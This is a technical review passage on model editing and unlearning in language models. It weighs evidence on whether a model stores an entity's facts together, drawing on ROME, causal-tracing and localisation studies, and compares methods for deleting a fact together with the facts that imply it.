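When an edit to Messi's native language also changes the model's answer about his club, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the two facts together. That conclusion rests on two assumptions, and the strong form of the shared bundle needs a third:

- The edit changed the language fact in the place where the model stores it.
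- The club changed because the model stores it in the same place.
- No better edit at that place would have left the club alone.

### What each account predicts

The table compares the two forms of the bundle with query-dependent retrieval, in which the model looks up a fact only after processing the relation.

| Hypothesis | Spill-over from a subject-token edit | Entailed facts about the subject | Edit at the relation token |
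|---|---|---|---|
| One inseparable bundle | Unavoidable, however the editor chooses the new value | Change with the edit, but not always to the right answer | Overrides one answer and leaves the bundle alone, so other relations survive |
| Separable attributes at a shared address | Depends on the added vector, so a better vector avoids it | Stay the same unless the vector changes them too, or later layers derive them | Overrides one answer, so other relations survive |
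| Query-dependent retrieval | Occurs when the changed name vector upsets later lookups | Stay the same unless the model looks them up through the new object | Changes the lookup itself, so other relations survive |

Heavy spill-over from ROME is consistent with all three accounts, so finding it does little to tell them apart. The inseparable-bundle account differs from the other two on whether an editor can avoid the spill-over, and an experiment with a single editor can't settle that.

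Entailed facts are only slightly more informative. If the model still places Messi's language in the Romance branch after the edit, that fits the inseparable-bundle account poorly, because the answer should have changed. But a wrong new answer fits all three accounts. Editing at the relation token doesn't distinguish the accounts either. RETS, which edits there, mostly leaves the subject's other relations unchanged, as every account in the table predicts.

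### Edits that work in the wrong layer

The first assumption is that a successful edit reaches the place where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used causal tracing to measure how much of each answer's lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. Then they edited the same fact with ROME at each of nine layers and calculated a rewrite score:

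$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}[o^*] - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}$$

The rewrite score is 1 if the edit makes the model assign probability 1 to the new object $o^*$, and 0 if the edit leaves that probability unchanged. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, layers with large tracing effects should also have high rewrite scores. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

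These figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with MEMIT and with constrained fine-tuning, and when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

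Another possible explanation is that causal tracing measures location badly. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three wordings, and the result was layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording. A measure that unstable might correlate poorly with editing success even if location mattered. Facts could then still have locations, but nobody could infer them from an edit, since ROME works at nearly every layer.

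ROME's formula does not require the edited layer to have supplied the old answer. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so an edit to one layer may change the answer by cancelling what other layers contribute.

The worked example with invented numbers shows that spill-over can arise in the same way. Messi's value was $(-2, 1)$, which gave Spanish and Inter Miami. Suppose the edited layer returns $(0, 0)$ for Messi and other layers supply all of $(-2, 1)$. Edit B adds $(4, -1.5)$ as before, so the sum becomes $(2, -0.5)$ and the model outputs German and Barcelona. The edit succeeds and causes spill-over even though the edited layer held neither fact.

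*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) provides evidence that edits to GPT-2 XL can work like this. The researchers took pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and replaced part or all of an MLP layer's key in one prompt with the key from the other. Replacing a single well-chosen direction often changed the answer from Paris to Rome, but replacing the entire key had almost no effect. If the layer normally supplied the location, replacing the entire key should have worked too. The chosen direction seems to have activated a route through the layer that the model doesn't normally use.

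They then compared ROME edits with a related intervention on a single direction and found the two very similar in layers 20 to 35. They argue that most MLP layers on the path between a component that writes some information and one that reads it will contain such a direction, whether or not the layer helps to recall the fact. The comparison shows that an edit can succeed in a layer where the fact isn't stored. It doesn't show that ordinary ROME edits do this, because ROME usually edits layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, just below that range.

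### The best edit at a random place

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question more generally whether editing can show where information is stored. They study truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. In earlier work, researchers had trained a classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and added a fixed vector to their outputs. This made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random heads, using 16 different random selections, it was much less effective and often had no noticeable effect.

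That may be weaker evidence than it looks that the selected heads encode truthfulness. The recipe derives its vector from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads, so it may simply produce poor vectors for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the selected heads, this worked about as well as training all the heads' output weights together, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the full training, though none of the 5 had an accurate classifier.

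Truthfulness is a broad tendency that affects many answers, and there may be many more ways to change it in a model than to change one fact about Messi. The result therefore doesn't show that individual facts lack a location. But the same mistake is possible with facts, because a weak editing method can make one place look special only because the method suits that place better than others.

Spill-over does not by itself prove that facts are stored together. If a ROME edit to another fact about Messi also changes his club, the cause may be that his attributes are inseparable, or that ROME chose a bad vector. To tell which, we would have to compare the edit with the least harmful edit that is equally strong and made at the same place. The comparison between ROME and TOP comes close to this, except that TOP does worse on paraphrases.

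Wang and Veitch also distinguish between weak and strong meanings of "localised". In the weakest sense, a behaviour is localised to a place if an edit there can change it, which any successful edit shows. In the strongest sense, the place must be the only one where an edit can change the behaviour, or at least a necessary one. Claims about where a model stores a fact usually need something closer to the strong sense, which a single successful edit can't support.

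### Does the location matter under harder tests?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, give the best reply to this objection. They argue that causal tracing tends to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, rather than those that look it up. Editing the components it finds may change the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the stored fact intact, so other prompts can still retrieve it. On this view, location matters, but Hase and colleagues used a tracing method that finds the wrong components and a test too easy to reveal the difference.

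To find the lookup components, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the internal vectors of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest, then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components selected by causal tracing, random components, random MLP layers and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random sets had the same number of trainable weights.

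When the researchers turned the prompts into multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new sport more often than models edited using the other localisation methods, by a margin of over 40%. In another test, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes. For the other half, models edited in the lookup layers recovered only about 20% of the true answers, compared with as much as 63% for models whose edits were guided by causal tracing. After the tracing-guided edits, a classifier could also still identify the original sport almost perfectly from vectors in the early layers.

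These results make it plausible that the lookup layers hold the athlete's sport. Every set of components received the same kind of training, and the comparison with random MLP layers shows that the advantage doesn't come from training MLP layers in general. This addresses much of Wang and Veitch's criticism. The classifier result is weaker evidence than the other two because the researchers also used classifiers to choose the layers. The advantage also mostly disappeared in a different task that changed every athlete in one sport to golf.

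Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model stores an athlete's facts together. Guo and colleagues tested whether the edited athlete's sport changed, whether other athletes' sports stayed the same, and whether the model kept its general abilities. They didn't test whether the edit affected the athlete's birthplace or team. The lookup layers may hold those facts too, or the model may store them elsewhere.

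### Moving the edit away from the subject's key

If spill-over comes from writing to the subject's key, an editor that writes somewhere else should cause less of it, and RETS does.

The side effects of ROME and RETS can both be explained more simply if an edit affects whichever prompts have similar keys at the edited position. Treating the side effects as evidence of where facts are stored would lead to different conclusions about the same fact. ROME changes Messi's club, which would suggest that his attributes are stored together. But everyone's native language would seem to be stored together if we judged by RETS without its subject constraint, which changes other people's languages.

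The model might still hold some information under the relation as well as under the name. When *Relation Also Knows* blocked the MLP outputs at the last relation token, the share of possible answers among the top-ranked words there fell much more than when it blocked the attention outputs, so the MLP layers there seem to supply many of the candidates. But the measure counts any language as a possible answer, so these layers could be supplying general knowledge about which words name languages rather than a stored fact about Messi.

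Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, go further and conclude that models store entity knowledge and relation knowledge separately. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J from either the entity side or the relation side, then tested whether each edit also worked from the other side. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits from the relation side succeeded nearly 100% of the time on relation tests but only 27.9% on entity tests. Edits from the entity side succeeded 99.9% of the time on entity tests and 96.1% on relation tests.

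Separate storage is only one explanation for this asymmetry. Fine-tuning and MEND, which don't write to the key of a chosen token, showed the same gap after relation-side edits, with entity scores of 23.9% and 22.3%. The gap may therefore come from how the two kinds of prompt differ, or from how well each kind of edit generalises. Wei and colleagues also use editing results to infer where facts are stored, an inference that Hase and colleagues and Wang and Veitch question.

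### Leaving the weights alone

Another control is to state the new fact in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if the model now gives a different club for Messi, the stored one can't have been overwritten. Changes to unrelated answers then show how often the test reports damage when the stored facts are intact. On LLaMA, Cohen and colleagues found far fewer such changes with the fact in the prompt than after ROME. Most of ROME's damage in that test must therefore come from changing the weights, but this doesn't show which stored facts, if any, were overwritten.

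Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They compared methods that change a model's parameters with a simple retrieval system, which keeps the new facts outside the model and supplies the relevant ones with each question. The retrieval system performed better in every condition they tested, including reasoning after many edits.

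The success of prompt-based editing isn't evidence against an inseparable bundle, though. With "Messi's native language is German" in the prompt, the model can copy "German" from the text without changing the stored "Spanish", even if no change to the weights could separate his language from his club. The control shows that the model can use a new value for one attribute while still recalling the others, but it doesn't show how the model stores them.

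It would also help to test whether a weight edit has erased the lost answer or only hidden it, as Wang, Tang and colleagues did by restoring the original attention weights. If the answer is only hidden, the spill-over shows that two facts share a route to the answer, but not whether they are stored in the same place.

### Small models with known facts

The dispute over localisation is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores its facts. Comparing localisation methods can only show whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) chooses which parameters will hold the target knowledge before training the model on the data, so researchers can compare the location a method identifies with the true one.

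Other experiments control the facts a model learns but not where it stores them. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 artificial entities. They arranged the entities in three circles, each in an independent random order, so an entity's neighbours in one circle can't be predicted from its neighbours in another. Each circle had eight relations, 24 in total, which named the neighbours one to four steps away in either direction.

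Within a circle, however, the facts depend on each other. If one entity's next neighbour changes, the reverse relation and the neighbours further away should change too. The model learned this structure well enough to infer facts left out of training, and its internal vectors formed a ring that matched the order of the entities.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace one entity's neighbour with a false one and varied how far away the new neighbour was. They measured how much the edit distorted the distances between entities inside the model:

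$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}$$

$D$ is the matrix of pairwise distances between entity vectors, and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table below shows the results for a circle that the edit was not supposed to change.

| Steps between old and new neighbour | Loss of accuracy (points) | Distortion, $R$ |
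|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.3 |

The model stored its facts in the same way before each of these edits. The edits differed in how far the new object was from the old one, and the damage ranged from almost nothing to most of the model's knowledge. The size of the damage therefore can't indicate how closely the model stores two facts together, because it depends heavily on which new object the editor chooses.

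The damage also spread much too far to come from a bundle of one entity's attributes. One entity accounts for a tiny share of the facts in each circle, so a loss of 75 points must affect most other entities. Takahashi and colleagues, who also used ROME on small models with known facts, found the opposite pattern, with heavy losses for the edited subject and almost none for other subjects.

This may be because Takahashi and colleagues linked their entities at random, while Nishi and colleagues' circles could have led the model to place related entities near each other. Under ROME's formula, an edit can reach other subjects if their keys are similar or if the added vector is very long. Distortion this large suggests that the added vectors were long, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of long vectors from that of similar keys.

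Nishi and colleagues call the distortion "representation shattering" and propose that it causes the loss of accuracy. When they used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly, accuracy fell by about 22 points in all three circles, and greater distortion went with greater loss ($r^2 = 0.905$). This correlation isn't very surprising, because the model derives its answers from these vectors and will probably give wrong answers if they change a lot. The experiment that varied the new neighbour's distance gives better evidence, but it changed the edit as well as the geometry. Nishi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the distortion is the cause.

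They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the vectors for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert false answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January. The further the false answer was from the true one, the more the ring distorted and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. But the experiment used 36 edits covering every month, so it is much weaker evidence about the side effects of one edit. The edits also changed the order of the months, so some of the distortion was an intended result rather than a side effect.

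Ren and colleagues offer another explanation for broad damage that doesn't require the affected facts to share a place. A model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit moves a vector by $c_k$ in direction $k$, the change relative to the usual variation is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sample vectors and $\sigma_k$ measures how much they vary in that direction. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Ren and colleagues list, the largest $\sigma_k$ was more than a million times the smallest. Even a small edit can therefore cause a relatively huge change in a direction with little natural variation. Whether this harms the model's answers depends on how much the later layers use that direction, which the formula doesn't measure.

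## What happens when the aim is to remove a fact?

Sometimes a company needs to remove a fact from a model rather than replace it. Data-protection law may require it to remove someone's personal data, or the training text may have contained copyrighted or dangerous material. Retraining without that text is usually too expensive, so researchers try to remove the knowledge from the finished model. Knowledge removal, also called unlearning, can fail in the same two ways as an edit. Deleting a woman's birthplace may change the model's answers about her job, and the model may still be able to infer the birthplace from the facts that remain.

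### One attribute, one entity or a whole topic

A removal request can cover one attribute of a person, everything about that person, or a topic such as the weaponisation of anthrax.

If a person's attributes formed an inseparable bundle, deleting the birthplace would also delete the job and the spouse, but deleting the whole person would be easier because it would take only one change. If the attributes were separable but shared an address, an editor could delete one attribute by removing its term from the sum, or delete the whole person by overwriting the entire value. Even then, some facts about the person would survive, because the model retrieves them through other names. For example, when the model is asked about the husband of Antonela Roccuzzo, Messi's wife, the edited layer receives her key instead of his.

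A bundle would help less with a topic, which spans many entities with different keys. It could also be a problem, because a topic often covers only part of what a model holds about an entity. For example, anthrax is also a disease of livestock, and a vet may need information about that from the model.

### Turning an edit into a deletion

ROME searches for a value that makes a new object likely. To delete a fact, an editor can search for a value that makes the old object, $o$, unlikely. It does this by replacing the first term of ROME's objective with $\log P_z[o \mid p]$ and minimising the new objective. The same approach applied directly to a model's weights is gradient ascent on the loss, the simplest removal method. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

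Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version, and one of the methods tested by Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Its loss can be written as

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta[o]}{P_0[o]}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $P_0$ is the original model's probability and $P_\theta$ the current one. The push on the log-probability weakens as the answer becomes less likely, though slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in those tests, it is still 18% of its initial strength when the probability has dropped to a ten-billionth of its original value.

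The other option is to aim for a neutral answer. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes editing and removal as the same optimisation problem with different targets. In both, the goal is to bring the model's predictions for some prompts close to a target distribution while keeping its predictions for other prompts the same. The target favours the new object for an edit and no particular object for a removal.

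Choosing a neutral target is hard. If a model gives Messi's real birthplace a much lower probability than every other Argentine city, the gap reveals the answer. A better target might be what the model would predict if it knew everything about Messi except his birthplace, but nobody can read that distribution off the existing model.

Neither option changes ROME's key or its update formula, so a deletion still adds one vector to the subject's value for every relation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, edit B added $(4, -1.5)$ to Messi's value of $(-2, 1)$, which changed both his language and his club. Adding half of that vector, $(2, -0.75)$, gives $(0, 0.25)$, which makes the language score neutral and leaves the club as Inter Miami. Gradient ascent would not stop there, and it would reach edit B if it continued in the same direction. A neutral deletion may therefore cause less spill-over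 than a replacement, but only if the search stops near the neutral point.

Facts deleted in these ways have sometimes proved recoverable, as the earlier work reviewed by Guo and colleagues shows.

### Choosing layers for a deletion

Where a change is made may matter more for removing a fact than for editing one. An edit can succeed if the new answer outweighs the old one, but a deleted fact should not be recoverable by asking a different question. This is a reason to delete from the lookup layers, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

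They found these layers for athletes' sports with classifiers, which work because there are only a few sports to tell apart. CounterFact has too many possible answers for classifiers, so they used path patching, which corrupts the connection between two components and measures the effect on the output. They first identified the attention heads and MLP layers that affect the answer directly, and treated these as the extraction components. They then treated the MLP layers with the largest effect on the answer through those components as the lookup layers.

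The fine-tuning loss combined the new answers, a sample of other facts to keep, and ordinary text. The tests did not establish whether the lookup layers also hold an athlete's other attributes. If they do, that would suit someone who wants to delete every fact about the athlete, but it could be a serious problem for someone who wants to delete only one.

### A worked example: deleting a birthplace

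Suppose a model can state several facts about Ana Torres, an invented woman, and she asks for her birthplace to be removed from it. The table sorts these facts by what completely deleting her birthplace would require.

| What the model knows | Go or stay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's birthplace is Leeds | Go | This is the target |
| Leeds is the birthplace of Ana | Go | It states the same fact in reverse |
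| Ana was born at Mill Road Hospital; Mill Road Hospital is in Leeds | One of the two must go | Together they imply the target |
| Ana was born in the same city as her brother Leo; Leo's birthplace is Leeds | One of the two must go | Together they imply the target |
| Ana is a nurse, was born in 1984 and is married to Tom | Stay | None of this implies the target |
| Leeds is in England | Stay | It says nothing about Ana |
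| Ana went to primary school in Leeds | Unclear | It makes the target likely but doesn't imply it |

A complete deletion must remove at least four facts: the target, its reverse and one fact from each pair. Of the four ways to choose them, the one that harms others least deletes the name of Ana's hospital and her link to Leo's birthplace, because the hospital's location and Leo's birthplace may matter to other people.

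However, this choice puts Ana's remaining attributes at risk, because three of the four deletions now concern her and share a key with her job, year of birth and marriage. A subject-token deletion has to remove three terms from the value at "Ana Torres" without changing the others, which would be impossible if her attributes were inseparable. Deleting the hospital's location and Leo's birthplace instead would avoid her key, but would put the hospital's and Leo's other attributes at risk.

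The reverse fact has Leeds as its subject, so it needs a separate deletion at the key for Leeds, which could damage the model's other knowledge of the city.

No logical rule determines whether the model should also forget where Ana went to primary school. Many children go to school near where they were born, so a model that keeps this fact could still guess that she was born in Leeds, and it might be right. Ana may want the school deleted for that reason, but then the model loses a fact about her education that she never asked to remove.

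### Deleting one fact and everything that implies it

Wu and colleagues tested whether existing methods can delete a fact this completely, which they call deep unlearning. They invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 facts about how they are related and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules for deriving one family relationship from others. For example, if Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, one rule implies that Wyatt is Camila's child. In a real family he could be her stepchild, so even these rules are not always strict entailments.

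A target is deeply unlearned if the rules can't derive it from the facts the model still holds. A minimal deletion set, $U^*$, is a set of facts whose removal achieves this, but from which nothing can be left out. Most targets have several, like the four for Ana's birthplace. The recall score compares the facts a model actually lost, $U$, with the best-matching set:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

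The accuracy score is the share of all facts outside that set which the model keeps. A perfect deletion scores 1 on both. Finding the best-matching set exactly can take too long, so Wu and colleagues generated many minimal sets at random and used the best match.

They fine-tuned four models on the invented facts, then tried to delete 55 family facts, one at a time. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested two methods that first overtrain a copy of the model on the target fact. The task-vector method subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. "Who's Harry Potter" leaves the original model's weights unchanged and lowers the probability of words that the overtrained copy makes more likely. The table shows accuracy once each method had reached a recall of at least 0.8.

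| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, 0.77, deleting one fact made the model lose about 160 of the 700 facts in the dataset. Who's Harry Potter scored so low because its recall levelled off well below 0.8, no matter how strong the setting. Gradient ascent could delete the target alone with little other damage, so the losses come from also trying to delete the facts that imply it. A single target can require more than ten deletions.

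The methods trained only on the target, with no information about which facts implied it, and Wu and colleagues increased the strength until enough supporting facts were gone. Some of the recall may therefore come from indiscriminate damage. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. A model that lost 40% of its family facts at random would lose 40% of any given minimal set on average, and more of the best-matching one.

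The form of the questions probably contributes to this. The family questions give both names and ask for the relationship, as in "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" (answer "Father"). Training a model not to answer "Child" for one pair may make it less likely to give that answer for any pair. This resembles the over-ripple errors after edits, where one word's probability changed across many questions.

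The results are also limited evidence about Ana's case. The biographical facts survived better on average, but that average covers all 100 people, so it could hide heavy losses for the two people named in the target.

### Cutting as few supporting facts as possible

An alternative is to first find the facts that support the target fact, then delete only enough of them that the model can no longer deduce it. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this on two much newer and larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. One target was that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which a model can deduce from the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and Ginny's father.

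The method starts at the target fact's subject, asks the model for related facts, and repeats this for each new entity until a path reaches the target's object. It also looks for names in the model's internal vectors that never appear in its responses. These extra names raised the number of usable paths by 66% on Gemma and 18% on Qwen. A language model then discards paths that don't support the target.

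The last step is a minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

The cost $c(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, so the method prefers to delete facts that the model is less sure of, which may not do the least harm. If the model is 90% confident that Ana was born at Mill Road Hospital but 60% confident that the hospital is in Leeds, the cut deletes the hospital's location. Ana's other attributes are then safer, but the model gives a worse answer to anyone who asks where the hospital is.

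Wang and colleagues chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths as targets. They compared deleting the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found, and the targets plus the cut. The path score in the table measures how completely the supporting paths were broken, with 1 meaning fully broken. The last column shows the share of 30 nearby facts per target on which the model's answer stayed the same. "NPO + retain" also trains the model on facts to keep.

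| Model | Method | Facts deleted | Path score | Nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 |
| | | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 |
| | | Minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 |
| | NPO + retain | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| | | All supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| | | Minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma4-31B | Gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 |
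| | | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 |
| | NPO + retain | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| | | All supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| | | Minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The cut with NPO + retain on Qwen gave the best trade-off, breaking most of the paths and keeping 89% of the nearby answers. On Gemma, the cut usually preserved nearby facts but left many paths at least partly intact.

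The perfect path score for gradient ascent on Gemma is not a success, because the model changed its answer to every nearby question and its score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 0.814 to zero. Its general-knowledge score hardly changed, so it had not lost everything. The questions about the novels offered "Unknown" as an option, and the model may have learned to choose it every time. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets even one fact on it wrong, so a method can score well by erasing everything the model knows about the fictional world.

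Deleting only the targets also broke more paths than expected. With gradient ascent on Qwen, 11.5% of nearby answers changed. If supporting facts changed independently at the same rate, a path of three facts would break about 31% of the time, but the path score was 0.799. The score may be higher partly because it also counts lost confidence and because some targets probably lie on other targets' paths. The deletions may also have affected the facts closest to the targets most.

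How much deleting a fact affects other facts depends on the training method. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent on the targets alone, the path score was 0.799 when they trained all the weights and 0.109 when they used low-rank adaptation on the same model. Both runs started with the same stored facts, so the difference is weak evidence about how the model stores them. The low-rank runs may also have deleted the targets less thoroughly, which the path score doesn't measure because it excludes the targets.

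The figures for nearby answers come closest to a relation-specificity test for removal on such recent models, but they don't isolate one entity's attributes. The 30 facts lie up to three links from the target's subject or object, and exclude the supporting facts that the search was meant to find. An average of 0.89 could mean that each character lost a few facts, or that the characters in the targets lost many and more distant characters lost almost none.

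The method also becomes less effective with more targets. Averaged over five removal methods on Qwen, the path score with the cut was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found fewer of the supporting paths for the added targets, so more paths stayed open. Any method that works from a list of facts has this problem, including joint neighbourhood optimisation for edits.

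### How far the damage from removing a topic spreads

A topic includes so many facts that listing them all is impractical. Researchers usually test the removed material and general knowledge, but not subjects related to the removed topic. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested those related subjects for biological weapons. They used a language model to identify 584 topics behind 1,273 questions from WMDP-Bio, an existing test of hazardous knowledge. For each topic, they retrieved 1,000 Wikipedia articles, from the closest to the most distant, and generated questions from the articles' facts.

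The result is a curve of lost accuracy against distance:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\,c' :\, d(c,c') = x}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is the removed topic, $c'$ is a topic at distance $x$ from it, and $U$ is accuracy, measured before ($\theta$) and after ($\theta'$) the removal. Distance is based on the similarity of the articles' embeddings. In a check of this measure, human raters picked the closer of two topics 85% to 97% of the time when one was among the ten nearest and the other was far away. When both were distant, the raters did no better than chance.

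Rinberg and colleagues tested eight removal methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All of them did the most damage near the removed topic, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance from it, though the pattern varied a lot between methods. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate a model without the knowledge, accuracy recovered smoothly. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on the removed material and lowers it on material to keep, did lasting damage at every distance.

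The curves were also nearly identical on different base models, which Rinberg and colleagues take as evidence that the curves depend on the removal method and not the model. The difference between full training and low-rank adaptation on Qwen fits this conclusion. But the evidence from different base models comes from only two of the eight methods. They tested ELM on four model families and RMU on two.

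Rinberg and colleagues also found that models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the nearest topics. They conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. Some of the gap may be desirable, though, because the original questions test hazardous knowledge, while the new ones test facts from an encyclopedia, and a good removal should keep harmless facts about the same bacterium.

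The size of the losses is also uncertain because the correct answer was option C for 44% of the generated questions and option A for only 10%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons because both models see the same questions, but it could if a removal changes which letter the model prefers when it doesn't know the answer. For example, a model that always chose C would appear to retain far more than one that always chose A.

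We can learn little about shared bundles from these curves because they compare topics rather than attributes of one entity. A change that reaches hundreds of articles must also affect far more than the key for one name.

### Editing and removal with more and more changes

If removal and editing are the same problem with different targets, we might expect them to fail in similar ways. Luo and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, a removal method, on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific cases, and changed facts at each level using between 1 and 10,000 training examples. The table gives rates for some of the failures in the models' open-ended answers. The full list for editing adds up to 130%, so one answer can show several failures.

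| Failure | Editing | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact survives | 20% | 35% |
| The change spreads too far | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |
| Performance on unrelated tasks drifts | 18% | 10% |

Editing more often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, while removal more often did not go far enough. It is unclear where in the hierarchy edits spread most, because the paper's introduction says especially the higher levels but its results section says the lower ones.

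The comparison is also between two ways of replacing facts, because Luo and colleagues used ReLearn to redirect each fact to a new answer and counted that answer as knowledge to keep. The differences may therefore come from the two algorithms rather than from removal. ReLearn also made weaker changes, with gains of at most 30% on the targeted subjects, compared with up to 50% to 60% for AlphaEdit in economics. A weaker change would probably spread less and leave more of the old fact behind.

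The study found that the model's answers became inconsistent as the amount of training grew. Each changed fact was tested directly ("Paris is the capital of") and in reverse ("the capital of France is"). The direct answers responded to the change at first, then levelled off or got worse with more examples. The reverse answers stayed much the same throughout, so the model held contradictory versions of one fact. This happened earlier when facts were edited than when they were removed.

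Luo and colleagues attribute the collapse to too much data for the model's capacity. For AlphaEdit at least, part of the collapse has a simpler explanation. The two questions name different subjects, so they have different keys, as with Ana's reverse fact. That doesn't explain why the direct answers got worse, but interference between many updates to the same weights might, since MEMIT's relation specificity also fell sharply when it made 100 edits at once. The 10,000 examples include rewordings, so they cover fewer than 10,000 separate facts.

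Removal affected related facts less than editing did, but with 100 examples it changed the models' internal vectors more. On a scaled measure of similarity to the original vectors, where higher is more similar, removal scored 0.861 and editing 0.852 with 10 examples. With 100 examples, removal fell to 0.566 and editing to 0.801. Luo and colleagues found that removal mainly shrinks some of the directions that a weight matrix can represent, while editing mostly rotates them slightly. The size of a change inside a model is therefore a poor guide to how many of its other answers will change.
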